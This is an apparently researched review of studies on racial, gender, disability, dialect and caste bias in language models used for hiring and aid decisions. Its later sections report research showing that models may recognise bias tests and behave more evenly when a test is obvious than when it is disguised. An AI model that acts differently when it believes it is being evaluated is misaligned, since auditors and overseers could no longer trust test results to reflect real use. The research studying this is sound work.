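Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the disability penalty in Olmo 3, the model family whose training data is public. Disability comes up almost as often as race or gender in its safety data, but the gap widens in more relevant conversations. In those about how people in a group are seen or treated, disability appears 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. In those that argue for a group's equal standing, it appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. These classifications matched human labels at least 97% of the time.

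The researchers then measured how a label affects the decision inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers that represents the text so far. They gave the model each pair of résumés twice, changing one candidate's label the second time, for instance from non-disabled to disabled. At each layer they subtracted one list from the other and calculated how far the difference pushed the model towards answering 1 or 2. They averaged this over 1,770 pairs and compared the base model with the assistant.

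Post-training barely changed the effect of the label in the early layers of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. By the last layer, it had shifted the effect by +0.44 for a Black candidate and +0.27 for a woman, but by −0.08 for a disabled candidate. Disability also had the least favourable average shift in the smaller Olmo model and in a large Qwen model.

This evidence is correlational. The data comparison covers only three groups, which differ in many ways besides how often they appear in safety conversations. Wang and colleagues suggest some of these differences. American law banned race and sex discrimination in employment in 1964 but gave disabled people comparable protection only in 1990, and disability law requires employers to make adjustments as well as to treat people alike. A model may therefore learn something different from human writing about disability, however many examples it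 sees. The layer measurement shows where the preference appears, but not which training examples produced it. To test the explanation, someone would have to retrain Olmo 3 with more conversations about equality for disabled people and see whether the penalty shrinks.

The ranking also doesn't fit perfectly. Race has more equal-standing conversations than gender and a larger shift in Olmo, but across all the assistants, women have a larger advantage than Black candidates.

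*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the smaller Olmo 3 model before post-training and after each of its three stages. The model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after training on demonstrations, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times after training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The uncertainty ranges for the three estimates overlap, so most of the change may have happened in the first stage.

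Yet the demonstration data contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they mostly associate the 15 occupations with men. Neither count predicts a change this large. The finished model also kept old stereotypes, as it was still far less likely to write about a female carpenter than a female nurse. Writing a story about a woman is different from choosing her for a job, but the result shows that word counts may reveal little about what a model learns from its data.

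### Bias that post-training leaves in place

All these experiments state a person's group or signal it with a name. When the signal is less direct, post-training can leave an older bias against Black people unchanged or strengthen it.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on an explicit and an implicit test of bias. The explicit test asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" or "white" to weapons, guilt or negative words. The implicit test gave the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asked it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. Biased answers to the explicit test fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the post-trained model. In the implicit test, where chance is 50%, the model linked "black" with the unfavourable word 64.1% of the time before post-training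 and 91.4% after it.

The researchers' explanation is that the assistant had become less likely to treat "black" and "white" as racial. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the internal activity for these words from the implicit test into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. The assistant's activity pushed the answer towards colour, while the base model's pushed it about equally towards both. When they inserted activity from a phrase that was clearly about race into the implicit test, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial reduced them to 42.4%. The assistant seems to have learned to suppress racial stereotypes, but only when it represents the subject as race.

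Some of the increase on the implicit test, however, may be about colour words. English uses "black" for many bad things that have nothing to do with people, and the 70B assistant gave almost the same share of biased answers, 93.6%, when prompted to treat black and white purely as colours. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is defensible for judging harm, but the resulting scores are weaker evidence of how the model would treat a Black person.

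*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave models tweets in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard American English translations, so meaning could not explain a difference in the answers.

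The 12 models matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. When the only evidence was a defendant's statement, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases if the statement was in the dialect and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for dialect speakers and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

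To test the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives that each model associated with a group from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). For people explicitly described as African American, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For dialect speakers, it did not change significantly (−1.15 before and −1.03 after). The gap between stated and hidden attitudes widened, but only because the stated ones improved. The comparison is less controlled than a matched pair because the two models belong to different generations.

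### How both patterns can occur in one model

An assistant can favour people described as Black and still penalise signs that someone is Black, because it can learn to respond to the two separately. Sun and colleagues observed this in a single model. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the 70B assistant paired the Black name with the bad word 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%, so the bias had reversed.

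Training data may explain the split. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Conversations about discrimination usually name the group, so training on them would give a model many examples of the word "Black" but almost none of the grammar of African American English.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar split in Gemma 3 12B and a small Qwen model. The models refused more requests when users stated that they were Black, but refusals fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American English. The study measured refusals of requests rather than rejections of applicants, and the researchers wrote the dialect instruction themselves, but the result suggests that explicit labels trigger safety-trained behaviour more than indirect signs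 of the same identity do.

Dialect bias has also persisted in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. All three generally rated the dialect versions worse. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the model saw one tweet at a time and larger when it saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger side by side. The larger effect matters for hiring, which often involves comparing candidates.

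Naming the dialect in these side-by-side tests widened the gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. This seems to contradict the idea that labels protect people, though the label only identified the tweet as African American English and didn't say that its writer was Black. An assistant may have learned to avoid insulting Black people without learning that their dialect is as good as any other. The study tested only finished assistants, so we can't tell from it how much of the bias came from post-training.

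Some of the problem begins before post-training. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) calculated how base models' weights would change if they trained on the same problem in each dialect. The two changes were less alike than those from two unrelated standard English texts, so what a model learns from one version may not carry over well to the other. Yang also tested reward models, which scored isolated words from the dialect higher than standard ones, but often scored whole passages in the dialect lower, depending on the model and the task. Mire and colleagues found a similar split between translated and human-written text.

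The hiring experiment could not have detected a dialect penalty, because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of each candidate's work in a neutral style. An assistant might therefore favour a résumé labelled "Black" in that experiment but mark down the same applicant's cover letter for its dialect in real use. None of these studies combined a race label and a dialect in one hiring decision, so they cannot show which would have the greater effect.

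## Hiring audits from 2023 to 2026

Employers use finished assistants, so those assistants' preferences matter most to job applicants. Since 2023, researchers have audited dozens of them as résumé screeners. Audits of assistants released since 2024 mostly find either no preference or a small one for women and Black applicants. The advantage for women is more consistent than the results for race, which depend more on the model and the test. One large audit found higher scores for Black women but lower scores for Black men.

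### One test for fourteen models

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They started with 6,006 advertisements for entry-level American jobs, chosen to match the companies in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. For each advertisement, they invented four pairs of candidates who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white, using lists from earlier field experiments. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared male and female names. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer and turned off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini.

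The table shows the share of candidates each model would interview in the race test, as well as which group it favoured in each test and by how many percentage points. Brackets mark gaps that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Model | Would interview | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (Black, 0.14) | (Men, 0.11) |
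| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (Black, 0.16) | Women, 0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (Black, 0.16) | Women, 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (Black, 0.35) | Women, 5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | Black, 0.37 | (Women, 0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | Black, 0.40 | No result |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
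| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo clearly favoured white names or men. Nine of the other thirteen models favoured Black names, and ten of the twelve with gender results favoured women. Three of these gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) could be due to chance, because they are small and the researchers tested many models.

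To check whether a gap could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs in which the two names got different answers. If race made no difference, each of these split decisions would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 split decisions, about 698 should therefore have favoured the white name, give or take 19. In fact 953 did, against 443 for the Black name. The test statistic is

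(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the white name in 871 pairs and the Black name in 904, which gives a statistic of only 0.6.

GPT-5.4-mini is neutral only on average. Changing the name changed its answer in 7.4% of pairs, more often than for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Some of them may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, and comparing pairs of white names would show how many. A model that looks neutral in a simple test like this may still show a preference when the prompt includes realistic details about the company.

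GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its 2.12-point gap means it rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names most, and was about 7% more likely to interview a candidate with one. That is slightly smaller than the 9% advantage for white names among the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. The largest gap in the audit was for gender, with Claude 3 Haiku choosing women about 26% more often than men.

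### Are newer models closer to neutral?

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this description. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gap.

The full set of models fits the pattern less well. The average preference for Black names is about 1.0 points for models from 2024, 0.5 for 2025 and 0.9 for 2026. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest preference for Black names. The average preference for women has fallen more steadily, from about 2 points in 2024 to just under 1 in 2025 and 0.3 in 2026. However, the 2024 average would be only about 1 without Claude 3 Haiku.

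Models from different years also differ in developer and size. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came out only four months after Llama 3.1 8B but is much larger, and it shows almost no racial preference.

The link to post-training is an inference, because Gao and colleagues tested only finished assistants. Changes in the text that developers use to train base models could also have affected the gap. The comparisons of base models with the assistants built from them are more direct evidence. Gao and colleagues also report that models that favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that one kind of training causes both preferences. But the correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, and about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

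### The advantage for women

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found an advantage for women, using quite different materials. The researchers made three versions of each of 300 real, anonymised résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. One was marked "Gender: Male", one "Gender: Female", and one gave no gender. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the three versions of each résumé by score.

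All ten models ranked the female version above the male one on average. The gap was statistically significant in at least one industry for seven of them, and in all three industries for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Llama 3 models showed no significant gap. In five of the models, men did significantly worse in healthcare, where most workers are women, than in other industries.

The researchers also cut the résumés to about 10%, 40% and 60% of their content. A recruiter who uses gender to guess at missing information should rely on it less as the résumé gets fuller. In eight of the ten models, the gap did not change significantly with résumé length, so those models were probably not just using gender to guess at missing qualifications.

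Ranking can make a preference look larger than it is, because even a small difference in score changes a résumé's rank. When Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the raw scores, none of the ten models had a significant gender gap. They suggest this is because scores vary much more than ranks.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name, and asked them to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so that a stronger CV would help both genders equally. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 valid decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model significantly favoured women. Women were chosen more often in every profession, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. The preference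 disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and divided the labels evenly between the men and women.

Choosing women 56.9% of the time means choosing 1.32 women for every man. On the log scale, this preference is more than twice as strong as the one Wang, Shen and Thaler found in forced choices, where the models chose women about 53% of the time. The two studies used different models and résumés, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The stronger preference also depends on the format, as it became negligible when the models rated each CV separately.

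Both studies found that models favoured women overall but also followed an occupational stereotype. The models Rozado tested chose women more often in professions that already employ more women, with a correlation of 0.48. Rozado leaves open whether the preference comes from the original training text, post-training or something else. Language models wrote all of the CVs and job descriptions, which may be more uniform than real ones.

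### Race, and race combined with gender

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of race using real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They used 801 applications that included both a résumé and recorded interview answers. They changed the names, pronouns and other clues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then gave each applicant a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

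The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's two models. To test whether the models were adjusting their ratings to suit the district, which was racially diverse, the researchers replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia and repeated the test on GPT-3.5. The pattern remained. It also held when they reworded the prompt or removed the interview answers.

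Averaging scores by race can hide opposite effects among men and women. An, Huang and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 (*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*). The résumés had randomly assigned work experience, education and skills, and names that signalled race and gender. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men with the same qualifications.

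*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. Being Black thus raised a woman's score by 0.156 points and lowered a man's by 0.303. The average effect of race across both genders is only −0.07 points, so reporting just that average would hide most of the effect of race.

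These differences are tiny on a 100-point scale but matter near a cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would qualify. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to qualify than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

An and colleagues suggest that the results could come from views common in internet text, from debiasing that overcompensated for some biases while introducing others, or from both. An assistant trained to favour women and Black people in general would not obviously penalise Black men. A stereotype of Black men that survived the training would better explain the penalty, but the experiment cannot show where it came from.

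Wang, Shen and Thaler stated applicants' race and gender explicitly and found no such penalty. Names may evoke stereotypes that explicit labels do not, or newer models may no longer show this stereotype. Gao and colleagues tested newer models using names, but did not report the race gap separately for men and women.

### Conflicting results for GPT-3.5

Gao and colleagues base their claim of a reversal on one model from 2023, and other researchers have found different preferences in the same model family.

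| Audit | What GPT-3.5 did | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Accepted or rejected invented candidates | Favoured white names | Favoured men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rated real teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Favoured minorities | Favoured women |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Scored real résumés with a stated gender | Not tested | Favoured women |
| An and colleagues | Scored invented résumés from 0 to 100 | Favoured Black women, penalised Black men | Favoured women |

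In *Hire Me or Not?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a result closer to Gao and colleagues'. When asked who suits which occupation, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 showed human-like gender stereotypes, while the newer GPT-4o-mini favoured women. The researchers suggest that training in how to behave may have introduced a new bias.

OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version, and only one of them found racial and gender bias, which was extensive.

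The cut-off between success and failure could also affect the measured gap between groups. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so the gap depends on how it treated the weakest ones. A scoring test also captures differences among strong candidates. When GPT-3.5 rated the original, unaltered applications in Gaebler and colleagues' study, Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score more often than white applicants, but white applicants were more likely to score at least 4. Those applicants differed in qualifications, and the estimates were imprecise, so this result only illustrates how the direction of a gap can depend on the cut-off.

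The evidence that most newer assistants do not favour white names or men is therefore stronger than the evidence that older models did. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names in one large and careful test, but that result does not establish what was typical of models in 2023.

### Where the older bias remains

The clearest bias against Black applicants comes from embedding models, which are a different kind of system. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of them in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and related texts get similar lists. A recruiter can use one to search a large pile of résumés for those closest to a job description.

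The researchers put 120 names on more than 500 real résumés, compared the résumés with job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked whether each group appeared equally often among the closest matches. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and female names in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, with other groups beating them in up to 100% of tests. These percentages count the tests a group won, and do not measure the size of its advantage or its share of the places.

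All three models were built from the base model Mistral 7B and then trained mainly to match related texts. Wilson and Caliskan describe no training against bias. The models' output in this task also never includes a decision about whether someone deserves an interview. The ranking could therefore reflect associations from the original training text that an assistant's post-training might have corrected.

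How common a name is also affects the result. Wilson and Caliskan used two sets of white names. The names in one set were more common than the Black names, in line with the larger white population, and those in the other were exactly as common. Switching sets could change which race was favoured in most of the tests. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore be a preference for common names, although a Black applicant with a rare name would be disadvantaged either way.

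Removing names does not guarantee similar outcomes either. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave nine general-purpose models about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. For each model, they divided the pass rate of the lowest-scoring racial group by that of the highest. The ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

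These ratios are often a poor measure of the gap between Black and white applicants. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American applicants with Asian ones, while the model passed 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white ones. Real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so unequal pass rates do not prove unequal treatment. A model that gives Black names a small bonus could still pass a smaller share of Black applicants than white ones if their résumés differ in other ways. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did best in the comparison.

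### Hiring outside the United States

The advantage for women also appears in Japanese. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) converted 60 of the JobFair résumés into the standard Japanese format and put 12 male and 12 female Japanese names on each. Five models read prompts in Japanese and scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.162 points higher on average, equivalent to one extra point in about every six comparisons. The preference appeared in both finance and healthcare, and for both senior and junior roles, although women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan.

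GPT-4o showed the strongest preference, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found no gender gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small advantage for women in Llama 3.3 70B. A model's preference can evidently change with the language and the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted the résumés from English, so they may not closely resemble what Japanese applicants write.

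Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave several mid-sized open-source models 332,044 real advertisements from an Indian government job portal and had them choose between an equally qualified man and woman. The models recommended men more often, especially for better-paid jobs, according to eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools 'Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles'* (2025). Other audits found the opposite, perhaps because they used different models or because this task encouraged stereotypes about who does which job.

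Field experiments in India have found that private employers discriminate by caste, a form of discrimination rarely mentioned in American debates. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested whether language models also treat applicants differently by caste or tribe. It compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special protection under India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. The study used 80 named versions of each of 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The four models, all with weights anyone can download, included the recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

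None of the models showed a statistically significant preference by caste. A parallel test with American surnames found little or no racial bias. The caste result fits the idea that anti-bias training mainly affects the groups named in it, but the models may also not have recognised some surnames as signs of caste. Earlier Indian studies had mixed results. Roy and colleagues cite one in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another that found no significant effect of caste, gender or region when researchers changed the names in interview transcripts.

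Individual scores could still change sharply with the surname. DeepSeek scored one version of a surgeon's résumé at 30 under the name Rahul Damor, which the researchers classed as a protected-group name, and at 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a lawyer's résumé at 78 under the protected-group name Sneha Yadav and at 55 under Sneha Jha. Roy and colleagues picked out these cases after seeing the results, so the cases are not evidence of a general preference, but either difference could decide whether someone gets an interview.

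## How the design of an audit changes its verdict

The hiring audits tested different models on different résumés, which may explain some of their disagreement, but auditors have also reached opposite conclusions about the same model, GPT-3.5. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether audit design could be responsible by giving models the same kinds of requests for financial help in several formats. The models favoured ethnic minorities in one format and penalised some of these groups in another. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) then looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and did not find it.

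### Rating one person or ranking several

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on about 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns. Each appeal had eight versions, under names that signalled one of four racial groups (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and one of two genders, for a total of 600. Lukk chose names that people in an earlier survey had rated as sounding similarly competent and hardworking, so that these impressions would be less likely to explain a racial gap.

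Fourteen models from seven companies then rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals instead, the advantage reversed for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 places behind white claimants, and disappeared for Black claimants, who did about as well as white claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind white claimants, although chance could explain that gap.

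These effects are tiny. Moving Asian claimants down one place in one of every fifteen rankings would produce the gap. Still, an auditor who used only ratings would report a preference for Asian claimants, and one who used only rankings would report a bias against them.

Comparing candidates side by side may bring out associations that don't show when a model judges each one separately. This fits the larger dialect penalties in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side tests. But in Rozado's audit, direct comparison brought out a preference for women, so it does not seem to shift models' judgements in one consistent direction.

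### Obvious and disguised tests

Lukk also varied how easily a model could see what the audit was comparing. In the obvious version, the appeals in a group differed only in the claimants' names. In the disguised version, each claimant also had a different story, so no single prompt looked like a bias test. Lukk rotated the names through the stories so that every racial group got every story equally often, which kept the comparison fair across the full set of prompts.

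The typical model divided the money equally in every obvious test of race or gender. In the disguised tests, it did so in 2% of the race comparisons and 28% of the gender comparisons. An equal share would be $2,500. The average racial gap rose from $36 in the obvious tests to $121 in the disguised ones, and the gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

Lukk measured the size of the gap between groups in each model's allocations, regardless of which group got more, so the $121 average is not evidence of a bias against minorities or in favour of them. Random variation also inflates averages of this kind. If a model had no racial preference but its estimated gap had a standard error of $100, the expected size of that estimate would still be about $80. A model that always splits the money equally has no such variation, so some of the difference between $36 and $121 may be noise.

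The models might split the money equally because they recognise a test and try to look fair. Or they might have learned this response from similar bias tests in their training data, without recognising that they are being tested. Equal shares may also be the right answer when people have identical needs. Lukk points out that a model that followed this principle consistently would also treat the groups equally in disguised tests.

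Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations by giving models four applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked all four equally every time, just as they did when only race varied, so equal treatment of otherwise identical applications is not a special response to race. It may still be a response to being tested, because the models usually described the hobby comparisons as bias tests too.

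### The stated cause of need

The models treated people very differently depending on why they needed help. Lukk wrote five versions of each story. In one rent appeal, for example, the claimant's car was damaged in an accident, broke down after the claimant put off a repair, or was damaged when the claimant drove drunk.

Claimants whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had made a poor choice, who in turn received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Among this last group, those who had started to put things right, for instance by entering treatment, received $795 more than those who had not.

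Lukk describes these effects as roughly ten times as large as the demographic ones, but the ratio varies by test. They are about 4 to 7 times the racial gap in disguised tests and 13 to 22 times the gap in obvious ones. Their direction was the same across all three tasks in nearly every model. The models gave less to people who seemed responsible for their own hardship, as humans commonly do, though Lukk does not claim that this is fair.

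### Looking for the reversal in other fields

Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 emergency medical cases, and put each under the 40 names Lukk had used. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four. Including the additional checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

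The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian against white, and women against men) across three fields and three tasks. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance alone, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. None of the comparisons was significant after the correction.

The ratings still showed a small advantage for Black applicants of 0.047 points in hiring (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The hiring advantage amounts to one extra point in about every 21 ratings. In triage the advantage was close to zero. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.003, calculated from its published standard error, but it would have needed one below about 0.0014 to pass the correction on its own. The hiring figure is half the size of Lukk's,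 but the two intervals overlap, so both studies may have measured the same slight preference.

The ranking penalty did not appear in any of the three fields, but the evidence against it is stronger in hiring than in lending or triage. After seeing the first hiring results, the researchers collected many more rankings, and could then rule out a gap of more than 0.052 places between Black and white applicants. That limit is below the 0.067-place penalty in Lukk's study, but Lukk found that penalty for Asian claimants and found none for Black claimants. In lending and triage, the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 and 0.23 places, so it could easily have missed a penalty as small as Lukk's.

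To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish smaller gaps from zero. They also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either.

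The reversal might therefore be specific to appeals for aid. It might also come from the ranking instructions, because Lukk required a strict order whereas Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. When ties are forbidden, a slight association with a name could decide the order.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results for yes-or-no hiring decisions also differ from earlier ones. They found a gap of 0.2 percentage points against Black applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points against to 0.2 in favour, whereas Gao and colleagues found gaps of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. The two audits tested mostly different models. Qwen3.5 397B, which appears in both, favoured Black names by about a point in the earlier audit, but an average over five models could hide a preference of that size in one. A name is most likely to change a decision when the applicant is close to the cut-off, and a set of 12 résumés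 may contain few such cases.

### Do models know that they are being tested?

After the main tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its own requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. When given a list of possible answers, the models identified every obvious test as a test of fairness. They chose the same answer for 70% of the disguised tests and for 74% of placebo tests, in which all the names came from the same racial and gender group and there was nothing to detect, so the 70% figure does not show that the disguise had failed.

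When the researchers asked without listing possible answers, the models described 89% of the obvious tests as checks for bias, but only 2% of the disguised tests and 5% of the placebos. They never described prompts with a single application this way. Listing the answers had evidently led the models to say they were being tested for bias. By the open-ended measure, the disguise hid the purpose of the test, as did the usual method of showing one applicant at a time.

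Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) also found that results depended on the question asked. Their broader study, *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and scored how well each model told them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on one model, lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08.

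A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts an audit only if it changes the model's decisions. *Value Leakage* (2026) offers some evidence that this can happen, though its experiment did not involve race or gender. The experiment measured whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence that described the prompt as part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in most of the models tested. This result also suggests that the models had not already been treating the ordinary prompts as tests, since the added sentence would then have made little difference.

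A model may answer test-like prompts differently even if it doesn't recognise them as tests. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with physical features such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompt mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, the models tended to use "he" less and "they" more. Making gender more prominent in two published bias tests also changed their results, and sometimes reversed them. Gao and Kreiss argue that models could have learned this behaviour from the many bias tests in their training data, where questions that mention gender tend to come with carefully neutral answers.

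Either mechanism could mislead an auditor looking for an inverted preference. A model that favours one group in ordinary use may treat groups equally when the test is obvious. An obvious test may also lead a model to favour a minority that it would not favour if race were less prominent.

### Names, labels and dialect

Most audits signal race in only one way, usually with a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling the user's race: a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations with a real person from that group, and African American English. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, asking questions whose right answer did not depend on race: whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone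 else had broken the law.

How the researchers signalled a user's race affected the answers more than which race they signalled. They measured how each signal shifted a model's answers across all the prompts. The shifts correlated at about 0.98 when they used the same kind of signal for Black and white users, but at only about 0.66 when they signalled the same race in two different ways.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one signal indicated an advantage for Black users while another indicated a disadvantage, and the difference was too large to be chance. The signals also conflicted on gender in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time.

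One reason is that models often do not infer the user's race from the signal. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer race from the same prompts, it identified users explicitly labelled as Black 99% of the time. When the only signal was a first name, it did so between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list, and when the only signal was earlier conversations, less than 2% of the time. A name-based audit that finds no racial gap may therefore have tested a model that had not associated the name with a race.

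That explanation is weaker for audits that use full names. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) signalled race with a first name and surname together in *AgentFairBench*, the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's applications, and found that the names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly. The names also gave an impression of social class that followed the racial pattern, so a preference for them could be partly a response to class.

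Signals of a user's race, such as dialect, also change other features of the prompt. OLMo 2, one of the open models, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than any other model's did. It may have been responding to the grammar itself. The prompt's reading level predicted the answer in all nine combinations of model and type of advice.

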